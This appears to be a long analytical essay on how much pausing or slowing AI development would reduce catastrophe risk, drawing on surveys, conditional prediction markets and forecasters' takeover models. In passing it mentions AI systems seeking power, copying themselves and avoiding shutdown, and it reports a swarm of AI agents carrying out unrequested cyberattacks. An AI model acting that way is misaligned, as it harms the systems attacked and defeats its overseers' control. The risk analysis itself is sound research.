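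A similar subtraction works for smaller risks. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% thought an extremely bad outcome was at least 5% likely, but only 35% wanted any slowdown. So at least 23% saw a risk of that size and still did not want AI to advance more slowly. Some of them may have thought that slowing down would not help. Others may have expected the benefits of AI to outweigh the danger, since 68% of the sample thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

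People can also want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern various developments deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. The figures were 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and 71% for worsening economic inequality.

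These concerns vary, which is one reason not to infer researchers' views from the loudest participants in the debate. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether public discussion, which a few powerful voices dominate, represented the field's opinions.

A survey of preferences doesn't measure how much respondents think a slowdown would reduce risk. For example, one researcher might think a slowdown would cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, and favour it because she would accept at most one extra point of risk to have the benefits of AI sooner. Another might think the same slowdown would cut the risk by six points, but oppose it because he expects AI to cure diseases that kill millions of people a year and would accept eight extra points of risk to have those cures without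 delay. The survey would count her as a supporter and him as an opponent, although he expects the slowdown to reduce the risk three times as much.

Support for a statement is even harder to convert into a number, because people with different expectations can sign the same text. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* agreed that the world may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. They did not have to say how likely a catastrophe was or how much the extra time would help. One signatory added that pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that a bad implementation could make matters worse. No single figure would describe that person's view, because the effect on risk would depend on how the slowdown was designed.

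An organiser could learn both the risk estimates and the preferences of the same researchers by changing the order of the questions. The organiser could first ask each researcher for the probability of a global catastrophe by 2060 at each of the five speeds in the 2023 survey and under a complete halt, and then ask which of the six options the researcher would choose. If a researcher's six probabilities were nearly equal, their preference would have to come from something other than the risk of catastrophe. If the probabilities fell steeply as progress slowed and the researcher still chose the current speed, they would expect a slowdown to reduce the risk but think its drawbacks outweighed that benefit.

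## Prediction markets conditional on a pause

In a prediction market conditional on a pause, traders bet on whether an AI catastrophe will occur, and they get their money back if the pause never happens. Unlike experts answering a survey, traders can lose money if they forecast carelessly. Hardly anyone has tried this for AI catastrophe, partly because the refunds leave traders with so little to gain.

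### Two contracts and a refund

Suppose an exchange opens two contracts on 1 January 2027. Each pays $1 if a global catastrophe happens by the end of 2040. The first counts only if a pause begins by the end of 2028, and the second only if none does. The first trades at 8 cents and the second at 12.

A trader who thinks 8 cents is too low buys the "yes" side of the first contract at that price. Someone who thinks it is too high buys the "no" side for 92 cents, and the exchange holds the combined dollar. At the end of 2028, the exchange checks whether a pause has begun. If not, it returns both traders' money, and only the second contract continues. If a pause has begun, it refunds everyone who traded the second contract and keeps the first one open. The yes side then gets the dollar if a catastrophe happens by the end of 2040, and the no side gets it otherwise.

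Let q be a trader's probability of a pause, r her probability of a catastrophe if there is one, and p the price. If she buys the yes side, her expected profit is

qr(1 − p) − q(1 − r)p = q(r − p).

The trader's expected profit is zero when p = r, whatever the value of q, so the chance of a pause doesn't affect the fair price. Two people who disagree about whether governments will ever pause can therefore still trade on what would happen if they did. The chance of a pause does affect the trader's expected profit, which is proportional to it. Prices of 8 cents conditional on a pause and 12 cents conditional on no pause imply a third less risk with a pause than without one, but not that the pause caused the difference.

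### Too little to gain

Take a trader who thinks that a pause has a 5% chance and that the first contract is worth 5 cents, not 8. She bets against it and puts up 92 cents. If a pause happens, her expected gain is

0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 92 = 3 cents.

But the bet has only a 5% chance of standing, so her expected gain today is 0.15 cents. At 4% interest, her 92 cents would earn 7.5 cents in two years, fifty times as much. If a pause does begin, the exchange holds her money for another twelve years.

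Someone who is sure that the contract is worth 5 cents would earn more by leaving her money in the bank than by betting at any price between about 2 and 64 cents. At 64 cents, the no side costs 36 cents and has an expected gain of about 2.9 cents, roughly the interest on 36 cents. A similar calculation for the yes side gives the lower limit of about 2 cents.

The contract for a world without a pause has a different problem, because its traders would almost certainly have to wait until 2040 for it to settle. Anyone who put up 88 cents to bet against it would give up 64 cents of interest by then.

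### What the platforms offer

Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus all appear to lack a question about whether a catastrophe would occur given a pause, a treaty or a training limit. Kalshi and Polymarket, which The Information describes as the two biggest prediction markets, take real money. Manifold uses a play currency called mana, and Metaculus takes no bets but scores its forecasters for accuracy.

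The closest market to one conditional on a pause is Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*, a market on whether AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Its conditions come from a Forecasting Research Institute study with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs the same outcome with the same four indicators. The table shows three of Manifold's pairs from May 2026.

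| Condition | Price if true | Price if false |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| An AI system is shut down for seeking power before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| The response to an AI catastrophe before 2050 is insufficient | 66% | 4% |

Revenue that fails to double is a rough sign of slow progress, but it doesn't indicate the cause. A shutdown resembles a very small pause, and the forecast risk appears to be more than three times as high if a shutdown occurs, presumably because it would reveal that an AI system had been seeking power.

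The prices are also barely consistent with one another. In each pair where one of the two conditions must hold, the overall risk has to lie between the two prices. That range is 5% to 13% for the revenue pair and 13% to 45% for the shutdown pair. Only 13% falls in both ranges, and it would require certainty that revenue will double and that no AI system will be shut down for seeking power before 2050. Traders in a busy market would have corrected this, but only two people had traded here, for a total of 230 mana.

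Metaculus had one pair of conditional forecasts whose condition was a real limit on AI. Twelve forecasters predicted that AI would be able to develop AI software in July 2028 if the United States restricted computing capacity before 2026, and in April 2027 if it did not, a delay of 15 months. This capability is a plausible step towards a catastrophe, but the pair did not forecast catastrophe itself. In Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023), 38 forecasters had put the chance of such restrictions at 1%. The United States imposed none, so Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast, and its accuracy cannot be tested.

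In other pairs, limits on AI are the outcome. On Metaculus, 52 forecasters gave a 30% chance of US limits on computing capacity before 2050 if machines match human intelligence by 2040, and 15% if they do not. If human-level AI by 2040 has a 50% chance, then two thirds of the scenarios with limits also have human-level AI, which would make limits look dangerous in a conditional forecast about catastrophe. In another pair, 28 Metaculus forecasters gave a 3% chance that a developer would pause training over a dangerous capability if a language model first passed a test of copying itself and surviving without human help, and 1% otherwise. That condition also failed. Another Metaculus question has a community forecast of 1% for human extinction by 2100, but it assumes that OpenAI solves alignment by mid-2027.

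### Betting on whether a pause will happen

Markets on the pause itself are easier to find, and some involve real money. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* contract pays $1 if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses training or development of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. The trading app Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* listed the 2026 version at 13% in June. Early that month, ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* listed it at 10%, with $4 traded in the previous day and about $5,000 in total.

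The contract's wording is so broad that Anthropic's six-week delay might qualify, if a postponed start counts as a pause. A contract that could be settled by such a short delay would be a poor condition for a question about catastrophe. Kalshi's rules also bar employees of the four companies and anyone with inside information from trading, which excludes the people Hanson most wants in a market that guides decisions.

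On 10 October 2026, Polymarket's traders gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. Two other Polymarket questions concern laws that might slow AI down. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* lists 597 traders and $96,465 of trading by June 2026. That market would resolve to yes if a federal law limited training, but also if one stopped companies from using AI to deal with customers. Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* lists 260 traders and $38,162 of trading on a ban on approving new AI data centres, which would still let existing ones train models.

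Manifold's play-money market on whether there will be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development by the end of 2033 has the best definition of a pause. It requires a binding halt or strict limit with real enforcement. Either the United States, China, the European Union and Britain must all adopt it, or a smaller coalition must commit to enforcing it against everyone else. In March 2026 the price was 23%, with nine traders. An earlier, less demanding Manifold market, on whether the US government would commit to legal restrictions on large AI training runs by January 2025, drew 80 traders and resolved to no.

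Platforms can give very different probabilities even for a simple question. When Manifold copied the Metaculus question about a leading laboratory announcing a pause before 2026, its 57 traders put the probability at 12% in May 2025, compared with 2.5% among Metaculus forecasters. If the choice of platform can change an estimate almost fivefold, a gap between 8 and 12 cents in a conditional market is a weak basis for policy.

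### Collecting after a catastrophe

Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* is a list of Manifold questions about human extinction. A comment on it calls these questions "mana-weighted polls", in which people trade only to express an opinion, because the winners of a bet on extinction can't collect.

A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is less absolute, but it could still destroy the exchange or make money useless. A trader who cares only about money she can spend ignores those worlds, so the price drifts towards the risk in the remaining ones. That would matter less if it lowered both prices by the same proportion, but a pause could change the kind of catastrophe as well as the chance of one. Suppose that a pause prevents superintelligence while criminals go on misusing existing models:

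| World | True risk | Catastrophes after which the exchange can pay | Catastrophes after which it can't | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 8% | 6% | 2% | 6 / 98 = 6.1 cents |
| No pause | 16% | 4% | 12% | 4 / 88 = 4.5 cents |

In this example the pause halves the risk, but the prices make it look a third more dangerous than carrying on.

One way around the problem is to bet on smaller disasters. Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, offers a series of such markets on LessWrong and argues that they suffer much less from this bias than markets on extinction. Manifold has a similar market, *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which is priced at 5% with seven traders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented there that an AI able to kill that many people would in most cases kill everyone. In his view, the market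 prices only the case in which half a billion people die and Manifold still works. If he is right, a smaller disaster is a poor proxy for the danger a pause is meant to prevent, and would be the wrong outcome to measure in the table above.

Another kind of market pays out only if people survive. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct* is about how high people in 2023 should have put the risk from AI. It will be settled by a poll of philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences that exist. Its price was 38%, with 17 traders. An organiser could make such a market conditional on a pause and hold the poll in 2045, but traders would then be betting on what survivors will believe, and survivors may well conclude that the danger was never very great.

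Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* also cancels all bets if humanity is extinct, and one of its answers is an effective international moratorium. A low price for that answer could mean either that a moratorium would not work or that it would work very well but is unlikely to happen.

### The price of moving a price

When few people trade, a small sum can change the price. Orrery's *The market moved*, an automated tracker of Polymarket, recorded a seven-point fall in one day in the market on a US safety bill, with a trading volume of $151.51. Nothing suggests manipulation in that case, but someone who wanted to influence a government could move a price this way on purpose.

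Refunds make manipulation even cheaper. A lobbyist who wants a pause to look dangerous might buy 10,000 yes contracts at an average of 14 cents, pushing the price from 8 cents to 20. If the contract is really worth 5 cents, she would expect to lose $900 in the event of a pause. With a 95% chance of a refund, her expected loss is $45, plus about $114 in lost interest on her $1,400. Normally other traders would profit by betting against her and bring the price back down. Here the price would have to rise well above 20 cents before betting against her earned them more than keeping their money in the bank.

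### Making it worth a trader's time

Traders give up no bank interest when they tie up play money, but mana held in a market until 2040 can't be used to build a reputation on questions that settle next month. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* defends play money by citing an analysis of how well Manifold's prices matched outcomes, and describes insiders trading on a public statement about AI risk before its release. People will evidently reveal real information for points, but that market settled soon enough for them to enjoy being right. The conditional market on human extinction had about 4,000 mana available for trading, and its two traders used very little of it.

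In a real-money market, a sponsor could pay interest on traders' stakes, which at 4% would cost about $82,000 over two years for every $1 million staked. The exchange could also accept the same dollar as the stake in both contracts, since it always refunds one of them. Both measures reduce the cost of betting but don't increase the reward. A trader who spends $1,000 worth of time on research and gains 0.15 cents a contract needs about 670,000 contracts, and a stake of more than $600,000, to break even.

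Under the scoring rules that Chen, Kash and colleagues studied for decision markets, forecasters would earn twenty times the normal payment if a pause with a 5% chance took place. Multiplying an ordinary bet by twenty wouldn't strengthen the incentive, because the stake and the lost interest grow just as fast, so the sponsor has to pay forecasters for accuracy without asking them to put up money. Suppose the sponsor offers $1,000 minus $1,000 times the squared error. A forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe under a pause at 8% when the right answer is 5% then loses 90 cents in expectation if a pause is certain, but only 4.5 cents if a pause has a 5% chance. The twentyfold payment restores the expected loss to 90 cents, which is still a weak incentive to think harder about the forecast, and it requires the sponsor to promise each forecaster up to $20,000.

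Alexander blames the shortage of conditional markets partly on the nuisance of refunding bets and partly on customers' preference for betting on sport. He sees AI forecasters as the solution, because they need no stake and will answer a question about an unlikely scenario as readily as any other. They now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. On conditional questions, the researchers he spoke to thought AI forecasters were still worse than top superforecasters, and would not guess whether they were better than an average smart person.

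## Individual forecasters' estimates of what a slowdown buys

There are few estimates from surveys or markets of the effect of slowing AI down, so the most specific ones come from individual forecasters. Several of them work for the AI Futures Project or write with its staff. They think AI is far more dangerous than the median expert panelist does, and they expect a slowdown to reduce the risk by a correspondingly large amount.

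### A cap on risk

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues proposed that the US government cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may create. Outside assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate a company's risk for a coming period, and a company above the cap would have to reduce its risk. It could do so by slowing down, withdrawing a model that had misbehaved, or using algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient.

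The 18-month "takeoff" that Gan modelled, from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts, comes from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues. In that example, the cap lowers the risk of an AI takeover from 75% at full speed to around 40%. The example assumes three frontier companies and requires the United States to stay ahead of China. Lifland and colleagues think China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

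They translate the 40% into an average risk of roughly 1% a month for each company. Three companies at that rate reach 40% after about 17 months, so the 1% figure fits a takeoff of ordinary length. If the cap stretched the takeoff to 30 months, using the whole year before China caught up, the average would have to be closer to 0.6% a month.

Lifland and colleagues describe themselves as "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe, and they offer their numbers, including the 40%, "for the sake of example". The 40% assumes a good version of the policy, but they expect companies to press the assessors to find their AI safe. In December, Lifland referred readers to a newer post in which the group argues that this kind of regulation is not currently the right way to slow AI down.

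### Plans that buy more or less time

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, compares five plans, A to E, in descending order of political will and time for safety work. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff. Under Plan E, hardly anybody makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, which implies that the cumulative hazard is about 95% lower under Plan A. Greenblatt, who is chief scientist at Redwood Research, ranked second for accuracy among 413 entries in AI forecasting in 2025 (thezvi, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*), though nobody can score his takeover estimates in the same way.

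Greenblatt also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* with five others. Published in July 2026, it is a scenario in which an international agreement delays superintelligence until 2040. Its lettered plans are similar but not identical to his. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026) reports Lifland's median estimates for these plans, assuming that somebody attempts each one from early 2029. The table converts Lifland's chances of avoiding a takeover into risks of takeover and adds the cumulative hazard.

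| Plan | Length of takeoff | Risk of takeover | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: companies race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 75% | 1.39 |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 60% | 0.92 |
| C+: domestic regulation slows the companies | About 1.5 years | 55% | 0.80 |
| B: the United States sabotages China's program to gain time | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 0.69 |
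| A: a verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 0.33 |

The plans in the table differ in much more than time. Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D, but Lifland puts its risk a third lower. Plan C+ lasts nearly five months longer than Plan C, but he puts its risk only an eighth lower. Time alone would not explain why the five weeks reduce risk more than the five months, so he evidently believes that a company willing to use its lead to work on safety is less dangerous in other ways too. At the extremes, Plan A's takeoff is six times as long as Plan D's, but he expects it to include 5,000 times as many years of work by safety researchers (a million, compared with 200) and 200,000 times as much computing power for safety.

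The August example also looks optimistic compared with this table. A cap on risk is a form of domestic regulation, for which Lifland's July estimate was 55%, rather than the 40% in the August example. The figures can differ because the July estimate is a median across good and bad ways of carrying out the plan, while the August example assumes that the assessors are competent and the companies obey them. Quoting the 40% as the expected result of passing such a law leaves out the chance that the government runs it badly.

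According to Hamamoto, Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His co-authors also think it is substantially better, but they disagree about how much. Their estimates of the risk vary less under Plan A, where they range from 19% to 30%, than in a race at nearly full speed, where they range from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director). Kokotajlo therefore expects Plan A to remove at least 60 percentage points of risk compared with a race, while Greenblatt expects it to remove at most 26.

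The six people, who wrote a 90-page scenario together, disagree even more about Plan C, in which the leading company pauses briefly. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover in that scenario at about 20%, another author at a third, Lifland and one other at about half, and the remaining two at roughly 70%. (Lifland's 50% here and his 60% in the table come from different parts of the project.)

Greenblatt's 7% for the 2025 version of Plan A is also well below the lowest figure any author gave for the 2026 version. The earlier plan allows ten years for safety work, while the takeoff in the later one lasts about six, which may explain some of the gap. An average over attempts that go well or badly will also be higher than an estimate for a plan that works as intended.

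The assumed starting date now looks too late. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. They now all expect AI that fully automates AI research to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. On that forecast, a government that waited until early 2029 to attempt Plan A would probably find that the takeoff had already happened. Lifland's 28% estimate assumes that it has not, which is unlikely on his own current forecast.

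### From a policy to a lower risk

An estimate of a slowdown's benefit combines four judgments: whether anyone adopts the policy, how much it delays dangerous AI, how much safer people make AI in the meantime, and how much risk that removes. An error in any of them affects the estimate.

The chance of adoption matters most for an overall forecast. *AI 2040* puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 3% to 15%, and the chance of Plan D at 25% to 50%. If the alternative to Plan A is a race, Lifland's figures imply that Plan A would reduce the risk by 47 percentage points. Multiplying that by the chance of adoption gives an expected reduction of 1.4 to 7 points. Someone who believes an international slowdown would probably prevent a catastrophe can therefore have good reason to barely change her overall estimate when one is proposed.

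A policy may also cause no delay. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI. In his model of competing laboratories, it does not slow the race because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up. He also finds that when one laboratory slows down voluntarily, its rivals slow only part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than a common rule would.

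Several calculations from December 2026 show that even a rule that constrains developers can delay AI by less than its wording suggests. The most extreme is Lifland's estimate of a two- or three-day delay from Anthropic's postponed training run. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted would delay it by 37.

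The delay is longer than the wait because the rule applies to every new model. Researchers always work with a somewhat older assistant, so they make slower progress, and the next assistant arrives later as well. But the delay is still only about four months, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time. (Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough.)

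Lifland's own calculation gives nearly the same result. He finds that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He assumes, generously, that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The agreement helps check the arithmetic, but both calculations rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so any mistakes in it would affect both.

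*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the same model but assumes that AI improves only slowly at judging whether a promising result has real value, a skill that is hard to measure and so hard to train. AI that beats top experts then arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 under the AI Futures Project's faster rate for this one skill. That 20-month gap is about five times the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait. The slower rate moves the arrival date both with and without the rule, so it leaves the delay largely intact. The delay would probably be somewhat shorter if ronbodkin is right, since Lifland and colleagues note that restricting which models can assist research has less effect when takeoff is slow and the assistants contribute less.

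Much longer delays would need an international agreement. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks one is enforceable because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan is less sure that countries would want to keep such an agreement, because monitoring has to become more thorough and more expensive as chips accumulate. In his example, two rival countries gain from cooperating for nearly 19 months. If both also commit to extra safety research that the other can verify, this extends to about 25 months, which is shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A.

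The weakest part of the estimate is how much a delay reduces risk. Researchers have modeled how computing power and AI assistance affect the speed of research, but nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, as Gan says in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A short delay removes a lot of risk if safety research is productive, but the same reduction could take years if it is not.

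In one of Gan's calculations, the leading country caps its companies' monthly risk while a rival country keeps racing. The cap lowers the risk from the leader's own AI but raises the total risk, because it slows the leader mostly towards the end of the takeoff, when the rival can catch up and has very capable systems. The 40% in the August example could therefore be a poor estimate of global risk if it leaves out the danger from Chinese AI.

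### Models fitted to the same judgments

Gan published four papers in November 2026 that turn the August example into a mathematical model. He sets the level of danger to match the example's 75%. He then assumes that safety research removes 8.3% of later hazard each month, a rate chosen so that a 12-month pause gives the example's 40%.

With this rate, the model gives a risk for any delay. The table shows the risk for the delays calculated in December and for a pause twice as long as the one Gan used. Each delay comes at the start of the takeoff, as in Gan's fit of the model, and computing power stays fixed during the delay.

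| Delay | Where it comes from | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| None | A full-speed takeoff | 75% |
| 2 to 3 days | Anthropic's postponed training run | 74.8% |
| 37 days | A 14-day wait before using new models for research | 71% |
| 126 days | A 60-day wait | 62% |
| 12 months | The pause to which Gan fits the model | 40% |
| 24 months | A pause twice as long | 18% |

The table probably overstates the benefit of the waiting periods. They would slow the whole takeoff, including its last months, when extra time does the most harm because the models already in use are most dangerous. The first delay also applies to only one company.

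The last row's figure for a two-year pause is calculated from the 75%, the 40% and the assumption that a second year of safety research removes the same share of the danger as the first. Replacing the 40% with 55%, Lifland's July estimate for domestic regulation, raises the result to 37%, double the risk in the last row. The difference arises because one forecaster gave a different answer a month earlier, and neither calculation uses experimental or observational data.

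The results in Gan's papers depend on the same inputs but take more steps to derive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports a risk of 8% if a laboratory first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then carries out the same development it would have done at full speed. The paper on competing laboratories reports a risk of 4.1% if all the laboratories follow a common rule that lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 69. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research, without delaying any capability, lowers the risk from 75% to 51%.

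Gan does not present these as independent estimates, and he repeats some calculations with a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%. The 51% then becomes 14%, and he lowers the 40% target to 10% so that the pause still removes the same proportion of the hazard. But a figure such as 4.1% looks more precise than the guesses behind it and is easy to quote alone. Citing the August example and the four papers as five sources for the benefit of a slowdown would count one group's opinion five times. Adding *AI 2040* would add little independent evidence, since Lifland worked on both.

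The papers are more informative about questions whose answers stay much the same when the inputs change. One is whether a regulator should take computing power for safety research from customers or from research into stronger AI. The better source depends on how much of the freed computing power customers could use after the takeoff, and the switching point is the same whether the starting risk is 75% or 25%. Another is why laboratories race. Gan compares risk under competition with risk under a common rule, and finds that if the contest for commercial leadership is removed first, over 90% of the gap closes when the starting risk is 75%, and 69% when it is 25%.

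However, Gan's racing model does not work for starting risks below about 11.8%. At those levels, no strength of competition would lead the laboratories to devote half their computing power to research, which he assumes they do. The median estimate from LEAP's experts is below that threshold even if progress is rapid, at 10% by 2100, although they were asked about deaths and his model is about loss of control.

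## Why forecasters disagree about what a pause would do

Much of the dispute over pausing AI development comes from disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is in the first place. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together two groups to find out why they disagreed about AI. Their final median forecasts of the chance of catastrophe were 0.12% and 20%. Someone at 0.12% can expect a pause to reduce the risk by at most 0.12 percentage points, while someone at 20% can expect a reduction of up to 20 points. People who agree that AI is very dangerous also argue about whether a pause would help.

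### Eight weeks of argument about the baseline

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. Eleven of the 22 participants were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The other eleven were "concerned" AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to put that chance above 10%. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

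The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A world in which AI ruled billions of people would not have counted.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though the debate caused little of that drop. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the response of governments and the public to AI that spring. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt in capabilities research now seemed more likely. This participant evidently expected restraint to reduce the risk, though nobody asked for a forecast under a pause.

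The groups also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and bring their long-run forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the concerned participants would be reassured if it was no. Averaged over both answers, the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

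The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted real demonstrations of danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites such a demonstration as one of its two reasons for slowing down: a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI platform Hugging Face. A sceptic could accept this as proof of dangerous behaviour and still doubt that it would lead to extinction. Sceptics in the 2023 project thought killing every human would be hard even for a very capable AI.

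A longer horizon narrowed the gap between the two groups far more than any crux did. Participants estimated the chance that within a thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population, or push people's rating of their own well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Both groups also put the chance of AI outperforming humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at about 90%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

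Counted from 2023, a ten-year pause would extend the time the concerned group thought was left by nearly 50%, but would extend the sceptics' estimate by only about 2%. The sceptics also placed most of the danger after 2100, so a forecast that stops in 2100 can't show whether they think a pause would reduce that later danger.

The two groups also disagreed about how well society would respond to danger. A sceptic who expects governments to step in when AI becomes threatening has already included future restrictions in her 0.12% forecast. That forecast might be much higher if she had to assume that no government would ever restrain AI, so her low number doesn't show that she thinks restraint is useless.

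### Questions that would change a forecast

In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to build "conditional trees", diagrams of events that would raise or lower a person's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. Researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions, some of which Manifold later used for its conditional markets. Eight superforecasters gave quick answers to all 75, then spent about 20 minutes on each of the most promising. Eleven experts answered some of the same questions.

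The institute ranked the questions by their value of information, the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that she expects the answer to remove. For a probability p, the uncertainty is

S(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is zero when she is certain and greatest at 50%. One question asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would prevent large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. A superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance and said it would raise his estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For his numbers to be consistent, his estimate must fall to about 0.05% if it does not happen. The calculation is then

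- uncertainty now: S(0.1%) = 0.0079
- expected uncertainty after the answer: 0.005 × S(10%) + 0.995 × S(0.05%) = 0.0059
- share removed: (0.0079 − 0.0059) / 0.0079 = about 25%.

The question's average score among the eight superforecasters was 3.55%, mostly because of this one person. The other seven must have averaged about 0.5%.

No question purely about policy ranked high. A popular question from a forecasting platform, about restrictions on computing power, scored 0.13%, while the top question scored 6.34%. The top question was whether AI would kill more than a million people by 2050 without any human intending it, and whether experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. Government action is relevant to that question, but only in combination with a disaster. One of the questions that experts rated most highly also combined heavy spending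 on computing power, agreement that AI is very hard to align with human intentions, and too little political attention to safety.

The scoring method gives low marks to any unlikely policy, so the 0.13% score doesn't show that forecasters thought limits would achieve nothing. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of extinction at 0.25%, the superforecasters' average, give limits a 5% chance, and expect them to halve the risk. The question would score only 0.11% for her. The score would also be low if she thought limits would reduce the risk but would also be a sign that something had gone wrong, because the two effects would cancel out in her conditional forecast. Only superforecasters rated this question, so the score doesn't reflect the views of the experts, whose average estimate of the chance of extinction was 16.8%.

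Neither study held the baseline fixed and measured views on a pause. The arguments in the autumn of 2026 come closer, since most of the people involved think AI could kill everyone. Their disagreements may also be easier to reduce. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) exchanged and revised statements until neither wanted to change anything more, and their positions converged a lot. They are only two people who chose to debate each other, but the 22 participants in 2023 hardly changed their views in two months.

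### What researchers would do with the time

A pause lowers the eventual risk only if people use it to make AI safer, and Amodei thinks they now could. He says that the idea made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Slowing down to study their dangers would have been like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models, by contrast, show researchers a great deal about how AI goes wrong. If slowing down bought even an extra year or two before models became critically capable, he argues, researchers could use it to reduce the risk greatly. (He means a slowdown, not a pause.)

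Lifland agrees that time helps but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI to speed up their work. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks researchers need. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

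Amodei and Lifland disagree partly because they have different targets. Suppose the risk is 20% and each year of research halves the remaining hazard. The risk falls to 10.6% after one year and 5.4% after two, which most people would call a great reduction, but getting below 1% takes five years. Someone who expected this rate of progress could agree with Amodei about the value of two years and with Lifland that two years are not enough. But Lifland also reads Amodei as thinking that a domestic slowdown could probably make the risk very small, and on that point they disagree about how hard the problem is.

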